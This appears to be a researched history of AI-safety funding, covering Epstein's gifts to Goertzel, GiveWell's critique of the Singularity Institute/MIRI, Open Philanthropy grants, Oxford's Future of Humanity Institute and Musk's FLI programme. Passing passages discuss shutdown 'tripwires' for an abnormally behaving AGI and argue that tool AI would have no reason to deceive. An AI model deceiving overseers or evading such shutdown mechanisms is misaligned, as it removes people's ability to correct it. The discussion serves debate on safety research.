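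The New Mexico fellowship is the best documented outside the emails. In October 2026 the Santa Fe New Mexican obtained university records of the $100,000, which came from Epstein's C.O.U.Q. Foundation. The university had at first told the newspaper that it had found no records, according to EpsteinWiki's summary of the report (2026). The letters reserved the money for AI research in the computer science department, according to The Brief's *Epstein’s $100K UNM AI gift prompts scrutiny over funding ties and limits* (2026), so it was closer to a project grant than to an unrestricted gift.

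Goertzel's list also includes the $2,000 that the Singularity Institute received for a videographer in 2009, which would be about 0.3% of the institute's receipts for the year. The institute's tax filings cannot confirm the gift, because American charities have to list only donors of $5,000 or more. Private foundations must list every grant they pay, so the payment should appear in the filings of one of Epstein's foundations if it came from there. The $50,000 for the book would have been large enough for the institute to report, but Goertzel does not say who received it.

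### Whether the donor steered the research

Goertzel says Epstein never tried to control the work, and that Epstein's suggestions about research did not influence it "in any way". He remembers that Epstein was keen on giving IQ tests to AIs.

Two proposals from early 2013 make the claim look slightly too strong. On 16 January Goertzel told Epstein's foundation that the core goal was a robot that could talk with people and show a basic understanding of its surroundings. Four weeks later he sent a revised version, *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence Using the OpenCog AGI Architecture* (Goertzel, 2013). Its core goal was a high score on a preschool IQ test, with questions in English, visual patterns, blocks and puzzles. Much of the rest was unchanged. Goertzel had probably learned in the meantime what Epstein liked and changed the goal to suit him.

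It would be wrong to make too much of this. A robot toddler had been Goertzel's aim since at least March 2010, when he and a colleague prepared a $3 million proposal for one, according to Epstein Exposed's *Ben Goertzel*, and an IQ test is a reasonable way to measure such a robot. The revised proposal promised that the engineering would not be "specifically oriented toward that test". Epstein never funded the testing scheme. The adaptation seems to have stopped at the application, much like the military justifications in DARPA's paperwork in the 1970s. (Goertzel now thinks that today's language models would pass the test, though he does not regard them as AGI.)

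Epstein had more influence over which side projects went ahead. According to Goertzel, he paid for the laboratory in Ethiopia largely to put out a press release about funding AI in Africa.

The Hong Kong government probably shaped the work more than Epstein did. Its fund existed to help industry, and 16% of an application's marks depended on the prospects for using or selling the results. So the first OpenCog project was about characters for video games, the second about toy robots, and the third about a smartphone assistant that could talk about films and other media. The robot grant was titled "Software Enabling Toy Robots to Learn, Communicate, Emotionally Bond and Display Individual Personalities". In his proposals to Epstein, Goertzel presented a more ambitious version of the same robot work as a step towards human-level intelligence "and ultimately beyond".

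Both descriptions could be sincere, since the same programmers were extending the same software. Goertzel had argued that AGI needs practical tasks to develop on. But he warned in the $80 million proposal that concentrating on any one application could produce a more specialised system than he intended. He wanted six applications running at once on a single system, but the Hong Kong grants funded one application at a time, each with its own product to deliver.

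### How far scarcity explains it

Goertzel told the South China Morning Post that scientists dealt with Epstein because "getting research money is hard", and that for AGI it had been almost impossible. This explanation is convincing for 2001, when Webmind had failed, Goertzel had three young children and was struggling to pay the rent, and American agencies had spent fifteen years moving towards narrow, measurable tasks. He told the Vashon Beachcomber, a local newspaper near Seattle, that the fellowship "saved me from having to get a day job" (*After Epstein*, 2026).

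The explanation fits the Hong Kong years less well. By then a government was paying nine-tenths of the cost, and Goertzel was short of only $10,000 to $45,000 a year. Four other companies sponsored the 2010 project and Hanson Robotics gave robots, but they apparently did not supply enough cash. Goertzel's need was real, as his remark about the pension fund shows, but he lacked the specific kind of money that was supposed to prove commercial demand.

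Epstein's money was also convenient. Goertzel told the Vashon Beachcomber that Epstein gave "without a lot of paperwork or strings attached", on little more than a handshake. He also called the sums "pretty trivial" compared with the tens of millions of dollars, perhaps as much as $50 million, that his AI projects had received from other sources. Epstein's share would be 0.7% at the top of that range. But a gift can matter more in a particular year than its share of a career total suggests. In 2001 one donor paid for Goertzel's fellowship, and in the 2010s much larger payments depended on a few small ones.

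Goertzel also argues that even Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and the linguist Noam Chomsky could not fund all their research from conventional sources. Epstein had reason to approach famous scientists even when they were not short of money, because by his time they were writing bestsellers and had "moved into the power elite", as a historian of scientific celebrity told Scientific American.

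Epstein also approached Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at MIT. In 2010 an intermediary asked Aaronson about funding for a research project, according to Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* (2026). Aaronson had never heard of Epstein and forwarded the message to his mother, who told him to be careful of "getting sucked into this slime machine" and reminded him that he did not care much about money. Such a warning was easy to get, though a researcher with a post at MIT could follow it more readily than Goertzel could.

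Goertzel told the Vashon Beachcomber that the 2008 case against Epstein had not been big news. The newspaper found reports from that year by CBS, NBC, The Guardian and The New York Times, among others, and the Times had reported that some of the victims were underage. A shortage of funding can explain why Goertzel asked Epstein for money, but not why he didn't look him up first, which he now accepts he should have done.

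It may also have made him less inclined to doubt what Epstein told him. In 2015, when Epstein's abuse of girls was in the news again, an assistant suspended a payment "due to the current environment". Goertzel replied that the coverage was idiotic, and Epstein approved the transfer the same day. That year, while seeking another $25,000, Goertzel suggested to Epstein that whatever had happened was between consenting, mature people. Goertzel says he believed this at the time because Epstein had persuaded him that political enemies were behind the case, and that he deeply regrets dealing with Epstein.

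Epstein got publicity. His staff put out so many press releases naming Goertzel that by November 2013 people were congratulating him on a windfall he had not received. A draft for Epstein's website, *JEFFREY EPTEIN.NET*, credited the laboratory in Ethiopia to OpenCog and to "the funding of the Hong Kong government" and Epstein's own foundation. By paying a small share of the cost of such work, Epstein could present himself as a government's partner in science.

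### What the matching rule tested

The fund wanted company money as a sign that somebody in business expected to use the results. The Innovation and Technology Commission's *Guide to Filling in the Application Forms* (2018), which is later than these grants, says the 10% is meant to demonstrate "reasonable market interest" and promises more favourable treatment to projects with a larger share. This test makes sense when a toy manufacturer spends its own money on software for toys, because the manufacturer loses if nobody wants the software. Novamente was spending a donor's money on its owner's research, so its payment showed that Goertzel had found a donor but was very little evidence of market interest.

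The rule required a company to promise enough money, but not to show where it had got the money. Under the 2018 guide, gifts from charities and individuals go in a separate category and do not count towards the 10%. If Epstein or Humanity+ had paid the university directly under those rules, the project would still have needed an industry sponsor, but the same money qualified once it passed through Novamente.

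Nothing in the published files shows that Goertzel or the university broke the rules. The 2018 guide explicitly allows a company that belongs to a member of the research team to sponsor a university project if the university agrees. Other applicants must find a sponsor with no ties to them. The exception makes it easier for academics to start companies, but the sponsor's payment loses its value as evidence because the sponsor is no longer independent.

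Besides requiring the 10% company share, Hong Kong had a panel judge the technology, the team and the budget, and the panel may have had good reasons to back OpenCog. But an approved project could not go ahead without the company share, so in practice a private donor helped decide whether it started. Goertzel told the Vashon Beachcomber that whether Epstein agreed to give "just depended on his mood".

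The Hong Kong Audit Commission reviewed the fund in October 2013, a few weeks before Goertzel asked for the $45,000. On sponsorship, it recommended clearer rules for valuing donated goods, so that companies could not overstate their contributions. Asking sponsors to declare the source of their cash would have addressed the other weakness. The Innovation and Technology Commission's 2023 guide still included the exception for universities.

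## GiveWell's review of the Singularity Institute and the later grants to MIRI

The charity evaluator GiveWell tried to judge the Singularity Institute's work directly, whereas Hong Kong's officials accepted a company's payment as evidence that Goertzel's research was worth funding. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky followed the institute for about two years and in 2012 advised against giving to it. Between 2016 and 2020 GiveWell's offshoot Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, awarded the institute, by then renamed MIRI, $14.6 million.

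### Two years of questions

Readers had repeatedly asked GiveWell about the institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

The discussion under his post turned to whether a tiny chance of a vast benefit can justify a donation. Nick Beckstead, then a graduate student in philosophy, compared it with voting. A voter in a swing state has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, yet voting can be reasonable because the result affects so many people. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million people on average, counting only those already alive. On Beckstead's figures, a one-in-ten-million chance of achieving that cut would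 save seven lives on average, so he thought it could be worth paying for.

Karnofsky replied that he too would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, if he trusted the number. He objected to paying when all he knew about a probability was that it seemed very low. He called such cases "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for money and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. The stranger can always offset the promise's low probability by promising more. Beckstead answered that people can often be confident that a probability is above some minimum even if they can't state it exactly. Karnofsky could not name any minimum for the institute's chance of success, so they disagreed mainly about the evidence rather than the arithmetic.

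When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, he told them he accepted that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity. He doubted the team. He saw few achievements he would call "impressive", meaning things many people had tried to do and few had managed, such as patents, publications and commercial products. The mission did not strictly require these, but he thought people with rare insight ought to be able to produce some, and that trying to would test the institute against something other than its own intuitions.

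The staff thought this was fair for an outsider. They blamed their changes of course and said the abandoned Flare language could have been impressive. They were trying to publish in academic journals, and they hoped to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet, partly to demonstrate competence. They also agreed with Karnofsky about Pascal's mugging.

Karnofsky then took his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, the donor whose support had impressed him most. In their exchange, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn wanted to see more work on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved abnormally. Tallinn admitted that such tools were hard to value when nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky said this was exactly his concern, and compared some of the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in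 use.

### The 2012 critique

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted to LessWrong in May 2012, Karnofsky argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out which route scores best and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the best-scoring action itself. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so he thought they could build an AGI that only calculated and explained. Such an AGI, he argued, would have no wants and so no reason to deceive anyone. It could also help researchers learn how to make an agent safe, which might make all the earlier theory unnecessary.

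He thought the institute was preparing to launch an all-powerful agent based on a theory that nobody could test first. Even if a hundred brilliant and experienced people had checked the proof that the machine was friendly, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nothing corrects them along the way. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would not matter for real AI. Both figures were judgements, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for the first. From these he concluded that the institute's work would probably have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make extinction more likely.

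The rest of his criticism was about the organisation. Its goals, such as "publish more papers", were too vague for anyone to tell whether it had met them. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no outside evidence of this, such as successful businesses or major prizes. He thought the belief did harm, because people who consider their critics less rational have little reason to reconsider. The staff seemed to spend much of their time on LessWrong, rationality training and popular books. The 2009 theft, equal to 22% of that year's budget, suggested poor hiring or weak controls.

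Karnofsky also doubted that the institute's famous supporters agreed with it. He had watched Peter Thiel speak at Singularity Summits and gathered that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Thiel's later account of his disillusionment suggests that Karnofsky had understood him correctly.

He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend gifts later, and wait for a better organisation. He rejected the argument that the institute deserved support if there was "even a chance" it was right. But he promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies.

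### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, had read a draft and already agreed with much of it. In his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, published in July 2012, he conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had few impressive endorsements and had not tried very hard to get any, and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development". At least three staff members and the treasurer now checked the bank accounts. The institute had won judgments ordering two people to repay the stolen money but had recovered only several thousand dollars.

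Yudkowsky was even franker in the discussion under Karnofsky's post. He wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that it had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because it was funded anyway. Unrestricted gifts had kept the institute going through years of management that a stricter funder might not have tolerated.

Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should use outside tests wherever feasible, but forecasts about events thirty years away can't be checked quickly, and he thought developing products would distract from the mission. He defended the time spent on LessWrong and the Summit, saying the institute had to build a movement before it could find the money and the exceptional mathematicians for a Friendly AI team.

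Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky rejected Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. Yudkowsky argued that a tool would need the same safety specialists as an agent, because both have to model the world and both can go wrong in hidden ways. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more powerful, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had already answered that point in his critique, arguing that a team reckless enough to release an agent for its power would be unlikely to slow down and apply the institute's theory, so the remedy would be security measures against such teams. Companies have since turned programs that answer questions into agents that act for their users, much as Muehlhauser expected. But the question-answering programs came first, as Karnofsky's view implied, and researchers have been able to experiment on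 them.

Muehlhauser also denied that the institute's case relied on one specific forecast. He argued that it required only that machines would eventually do most work, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that experts could start improving the odds of a good outcome now. The change could be abrupt even without an intelligence explosion, he said. If hardware was plentiful by the time someone wrote the software, one AI could become ten billion as fast as computers could copy it.

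Nobody at the institute defended the argument that even a tiny chance of making a large difference would justify donations. Muehlhauser wrote that the institute's chance was not tiny, but Karnofsky still had no independent evidence of that.

### From movement to research

In 2013 the organisation, by then called MIRI, made technical research its main work. It had sold the Summit, and a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the rationality training. When Open Philanthropy recorded a conversation about strategy that October, MIRI's staff were organising workshops for mathematicians. The researcher Paul Christiano was still developing results from the November 2012 workshop. Yudkowsky planned to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as he could, perhaps on Facebook first.

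These changes addressed the complaint that the institute did too little research, but Karnofsky was only partly responsible for them. Muehlhauser had begun reforming the management before the critique appeared, and the institute had long intended to start a research team when it could afford one. The critique did not visibly deter donors. According to tax data published by ProPublica, contributions rose by 51% in 2012, to about $1 million, and reached $1.3 million in 2013.

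### The 2016 review

GiveWell was able to consider the institute because its new branch, GiveWell Labs, could look at any cause. Labs worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and developed into Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy now calls itself Coefficient Giving, and Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy* notes that one of the old pages about MIRI redirects to a page of that name. Before Open Philanthropy gave MIRI any money, informal conversations with MIRI had helped persuade the funder to make AI risk one of its main causes.

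Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research unusually thoroughly before giving it a first grant. MIRI supplied five of its best recent results, all from "Agent Foundations", its programme of mathematical research on how a highly reliable machine should reason. Four of the results were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics shared the reviewing, and Daniel Dewey, the officer in charge of AI risk, spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the programme.

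Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was the reviewer of a paper on computer-checked proofs, who thought that few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy understood its advisers to be comparing the total output with what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years.

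MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. It may have been right, but in that case an unfavourable review would be only weak evidence against MIRI. Karnofsky had raised this problem in 2011, when he asked for achievements that outsiders could recognise.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant mostly for reasons that had little to do with the five results. Few people were qualified to judge the research, so the verdict might be wrong. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving machines the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did. It had also drawn people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open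 Philanthropy thought a case could be made for anything between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose a sum that would signal its mixed opinion. The grant was still the largest MIRI had ever received, and its second-largest contribution of any kind (MIRI 2016).

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Christiano, one of its four advisers, had worked with MIRI. It asked for results by newer staff partly to avoid reviewing work that he had helped to write. He had also thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Other ties were older. In his 2012 reply, Muehlhauser described Dewey as a research associate of the Singularity Institute and credited Beckstead, who led the 2016 investigation, with helping to outline a paper on AI risk. Beckstead, Tuna and another of the advisers, Dario Amodei, had commented on the draft of Karnofsky's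 critique. The review was unflattering despite these ties, which show how few people were able to assess MIRI.

### Larger grants with shorter explanations

| Year | Grant | Average per year | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $500,000 | MIRI's past influence, and doubt about the review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1,250,000 | One very favourable expert review |
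| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $1,326,250 | A committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $3,851,875 | A committee's combined judgements |

In 2017 a leading machine learning researcher interested in AI safety wrote a very positive review of "logical induction", one of the five results from 2016. Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but that it was now more confident that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This reasoning differs from the argument Karnofsky had rejected, since an independent expert's opinion is some evidence about the probability. But the evidence is thin, because Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody both so well qualified and so enthusiastic, and the more people a funder consults, the more likely one of them is to be enthusiastic.

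The Committee for Effective Altruism Support, named after the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, handled the next two grants. For the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy referred readers to its earlier accounts of the pros and cons. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) did the same for the following grant, and explained that the committee had set the sum by combining its members' judgements. The yearly amount had risen nearly eightfold since 2016, and the published explanation had become much shorter.

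About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo and other funders covered his part, so MIRI (2020) reported no loss. Receiving the money through a grant-maker protected MIRI from the effects of losing a donor, a protection Goertzel lacked when he depended on Epstein's mood.

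MIRI expected an average of $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021, including the rest of the 2019 grant. That average would be 56% of the $7,839,756 in revenue on MIRI's 2020 tax return. If half of the new grant and all the remaining 2019 money arrived in 2020, Open Philanthropy's share was 63%. The entire new grant cannot have counted as income that year, because it was larger than all the contributions on the return. In 2010, Thiel's $250,000 had been about 27% of revenue.

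### Who pays for MIRI now

Cryptocurrency investors soon replaced Open Philanthropy as MIRI's main source of money. Contributions jumped to $25.8 million in 2021. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, shows only $5.3 million for 2021 because it excludes "unusual grants", large unexpected gifts that a charity may leave out when calculating its public support. These gifts therefore came to about $20.5 million, or 79% of the year's contributions. Their most likely main source is an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, whom MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists first among its largest contributors, for gifts in 2018 and 2021.

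Since then MIRI has paid its costs mostly from savings. Contributions fell to $1.6 million in 2022 and $596,000 in 2024, far too little to include another grant as large as the one in 2020. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024. Contributions covered only 9% of that, and its investments brought in slightly more. Net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024, enough for a little over two years at the 2024 rate of spending.

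A different anonymous Ethereum investor gave money in 2026 and is now fourth on the list, behind Open Philanthropy and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The list appears to be ordered by amount given, which would mean the new donor has given more than the Thiel Foundation. Tallinn was below the Thiel Foundation in MIRI's November 2024 list and is now above it, so he has probably given a substantial sum recently too.

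### Whether MIRI became less dependent

Professional grant-making made MIRI more dependent on one funder for several years, as the share of its funding that came from its largest funder roughly doubled. It also improved the terms, since Open Philanthropy published its doubts, promised money years ahead and let MIRI spend it on general costs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover only about half of MIRI's budget, so MIRI still needed other supporters.

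There is little sign that MIRI changed its research to please Open Philanthropy, though the timing of one change is suggestive. In May 2016, a few months before the first grant, MIRI announced a second programme closer to ordinary machine learning, and Open Philanthropy named good results from it as one possible reason to renew the grant. But when Open Philanthropy greatly increased its funding in 2017, it was rewarding MIRI's work on logical induction, which belonged to the older theoretical programme the reviewers had doubted, so MIRI had no financial reason to abandon that programme.

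In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public outreach, its biggest change of direction. It had more than $19 million in reserve at the time and did not need any funder's approval. After the change, its tax return still listed among its purposes building, if necessary, a smarter-than-human intelligence with "humane, stable goals".

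## The university route: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the 2015 grants paid for by Elon Musk

While MIRI worked outside the universities, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pursued many of the same concerns at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The institute studied the largest questions about humanity's future, chiefly existential risks, meaning ways in which humanity could die out early or lose its long-term potential. The two organisations had close ties. In November 2006 Bostrom's institute started the group blog from which LessWrong later grew, and Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes. At Oxford, Bostrom could compete for public research grants, but the university controlled whom he could hire. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity run by volunteers, used Elon Musk's money to bring mainstream computer scientists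 into the same field.

### James Martin's gift

Bostrom's first funding came from James Martin, a technology writer turned philanthropist. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also retells a story that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for large donors. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom's institute received £1.3 million from him between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of that sum.

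Most of the amounts below come from Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers.

| Years | Source | Amount | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | European Union, for a project on human enhancement | Not known | Public |
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through the Oxford school named after him | £1.3 million | Private |
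| 2012–2014 | The Martin School's programme on future technology | £1.2 million | Mainly private |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, an insurance company | £0.9 million | Private |
| Before 2016 | Individual donors | £760,000 | Private |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | Private |
| 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million | Public |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | Private |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.4 million | Private |

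Private sources promised the institute about £20 million, more than ten times the only public grant whose size is known. Two-thirds of the promised money was in a single award, which the institute never fully spent.

Sandberg puts the Martin School's share of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 at 60%, with 20% each from Amlin and private donors. These shares add up to 100% without the European Union's project or the two large grants of 2015, so the Martin School's true share must have been lower.

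### Whether donors spared it from "the latest grant fad"

A critic of the Singularity Institute asked on LessWrong why Yudkowsky didn't work at a university, as Bostrom did. Another reader answered that Bostrom had also needed to found his own institute and paid for it mostly with donations, mainly Martin's. The reader said the donations let Bostrom's staff study what they thought important instead of "slanting work in favor of the latest grant fad". The reader added that Bostrom's work on superintelligence did much less for a philosopher's career than more conventional topics would have.

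The institute's early publications only partly support this claim. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was the European Union's study of the ethics of human enhancement, in which the Oxford team covered ways of improving thinking and memory. The staff wrote the required reports and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more. Besides the director, the institute had only three salaried researchers, who felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal research. Sandberg admits that some of the work was done "just to pay the bills".

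Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. The range of topics made some potential donors doubt that it had a clear focus. A member of the institute replied on LessWrong, in a comment that Sandberg quotes, that the staff had to "chase academic funding pots" because private donors did not give enough. Donors who withheld money because of the less relevant papers would therefore make the problem worse.

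Bostrom and Savulescu had both been interested in human enhancement before the institute existed, so the European Union did not simply impose the topic. The institute's work for Amlin, a private company, was a clearer diversion. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same few catastrophe models, because an error in one model could hurt many firms at once. The institute worked on this question for about three years and produced a system for scoring the danger in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed it to another group at Oxford.

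The best evidence for the claim is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In 2009 he began a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, which he published in 2014. A project grant for the original book might have obliged him to finish it as planned. With Martin's money, he was free to change the subject. The rest of the institute also turned toward AI. It held its first conference on the subject in January 2011 and hired its first two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. The donors gave Bostrom time for the work that made the institute famous, but his colleagues still had to seek grants because the donations were too small to support them as well.

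### The European Research Council's terms

By 2015 Bostrom had written a bestseller, and that August the European Research Council, an EU body that chooses projects through expert review, awarded him €2 million for work close to his main interests. Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) explains that he wanted to improve on the precautionary principle, which calls for caution about a new technology until scientists know how dangerous it is. Bostrom objected that the research needed to find out can itself be dangerous. An experiment in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might cause the harm it was meant to measure. He also argued that many decisions depend less on the remaining scientific questions than on moral ones, such as what people owe to future generations.

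CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, records the plan for the grant. The team would first develop methods for choosing between policies when people are unsure which moral theory is right, partly by borrowing from voting theory. It would then add uncertainty about the facts, including the bias that arises because people can only look back on a history they survived, which may make past dangers seem smaller than they were. Finally, it would derive practical rules from three case studies: geoengineering, biotechnology that could also be used as a weapon, and AI.

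The researchers had to report their progress on each part of this plan. Open Philanthropy's 2017 gift required much less planning, since most of it went into reserves. The Future of Humanity Institute said the reserves would let it hire talented people more flexibly and depend less on the "large block academic grants" that provided much of its funding.

The council's plan left room for changes. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the year to March 2021, lists a study of information hazards, meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread, in place of the one on geoengineering. It also lists a long study of AI by the engineer Eric Drexler. The publications listed in CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* include Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which argues that technology may reach a level at which civilisation is almost certain to be devastated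 unless countries coordinate globally in the right way.

The institute would probably have studied these subjects with donors' money too, so the European grant distorted its research less than the earlier European project or Amlin's money had. Expert reviewers may also have found Bostrom easier to support once he had made his reputation, in years that private donors had paid for. In 2005, by Sandberg's account, the institute had none of the things academic funders look for, such as prestige, a track record or a home in one discipline.

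### More money than it could spend

Open Philanthropy then became the institute's most important funder. In July 2018 it awarded the institute up to £13,428,434 over three years, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. Sandberg calls this funding unrestricted, but the largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers, research on biological risks, and a group working on AI governance. Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million by its last update and made the rest conditional on the institute hiring people.

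Hiring became the main obstacle. The institute had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, had to process every appointment. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. Sandberg writes that a large part of the 2018 award remained unspent as a result. The AI governance group, by then the institute's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation.

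Dismissing staff at Oxford was almost impossible, so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and renewed only about 30% of them. This made a hiring freeze especially damaging, because without new appointments the staff was bound to shrink quickly. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes a closing notice in which the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds." Sandberg complains of slow decisions and rigid rules. He says that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. He also accepts some of the blame, writing that the institute put too little effort into university politics, kept its informal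 structure too long as it grew, and several times offended other parts of the university with badly judged messages.

The faculty's own reasons are much harder to establish. Émile Torres, a former supporter of Bostrom's ideas who became a prominent critic, offered one explanation in press coverage that Drezner quotes. Torres, who was outside the faculty, understood that the "last straw" for the philosophers was a 1996 email in which Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologised for the email in January 2023. The freeze had begun three years earlier, so the controversy cannot explain it, though it may have influenced the decision about contracts in late 2023.

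A lack of money had limited the institute's work earlier in its life, but by the end the faculty would not let it use the money it had. MIRI had less prestige, but it had no host institution that could stop it from hiring.

### Musk's $10 million

The Future of Life Institute instead paid researchers at many universities. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it in March 2014 with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, who had donated to the Singularity Institute. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and circulated an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed the letter. After the conference Musk announced a $10 million donation for a worldwide research programme.

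The institute offered about $6 million of this in a first round of grants for single projects and new research centres. Nearly 300 applicants responded. AI experts reviewed the first proposals, and the institute invited the more promising applicants to send fuller ones. A panel met in late June and selected 37 projects.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the funder added $1,186,000. After reading the applications, Open Philanthropy thought $6 million would leave several good ones unfunded. Musk also required the institute to pay for $2 million of work in each of three years, which made the whole sum hard to spend. If a quarter of the first year's money had gone to one-year projects, the institute would have had $500,000 without a project to fund in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's contribution allowed the panel to support shorter projects,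 and it also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over more time.

Together the two funders provided about $7.2 million, an average of $194,000 per project. Sandberg reports that researchers at Bostrom's institute received $1.8 million, a quarter of the total. Much of this probably went to a new Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy, since a centre costs more than a single project. MIRI also won a grant, for research by Benja Fallenstein on keeping superintelligent machines aligned with human values. People from the singularitarians' circle therefore received more than a quarter of the money.

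But they were a minority of the winners. Open Philanthropy counted five applicants with past or present ties to Bostrom's institute, two proposals from MIRI and two from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Even if all of these succeeded, about 28 of the 37 grants went to other people, and probably most of the money did too. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University worked on systems that detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Others studied autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on the economy.

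The circle's success raises a question about fairness, because Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, was heavily involved in running the competition. He was also a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision to contribute. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and many others, and judged that the panel had chosen on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. This judgement is somewhat reassuring, but Open Philanthropy was a partner in the programme and had its own ties to the applicants.

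Open Philanthropy's criticisms were mostly about the terms of the competition. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it limited universities' overhead charges to 15%, which some applicants were unsure how to negotiate. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the proposals took so much work for so little money. Some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the two rounds, and few of the winners worked on deep learning, which became the basis of the most capable AI systems. Open Philanthropy suspected that the terms were partly to blame. If so, the competition unintentionally discouraged researchers whose time was in the greatest demand.

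### Robin Hanson's application

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, sent a proposal to the Future of Life Institute on 17 May 2015. He had written for the Extropians' magazine in the 1990s, had spent nine years writing AI software, and was a research associate of Bostrom's institute. His proposal and the later budget survive in George Mason's *Proposal Budget Summary*, and they show in more detail what an applicant offered and what the work cost.

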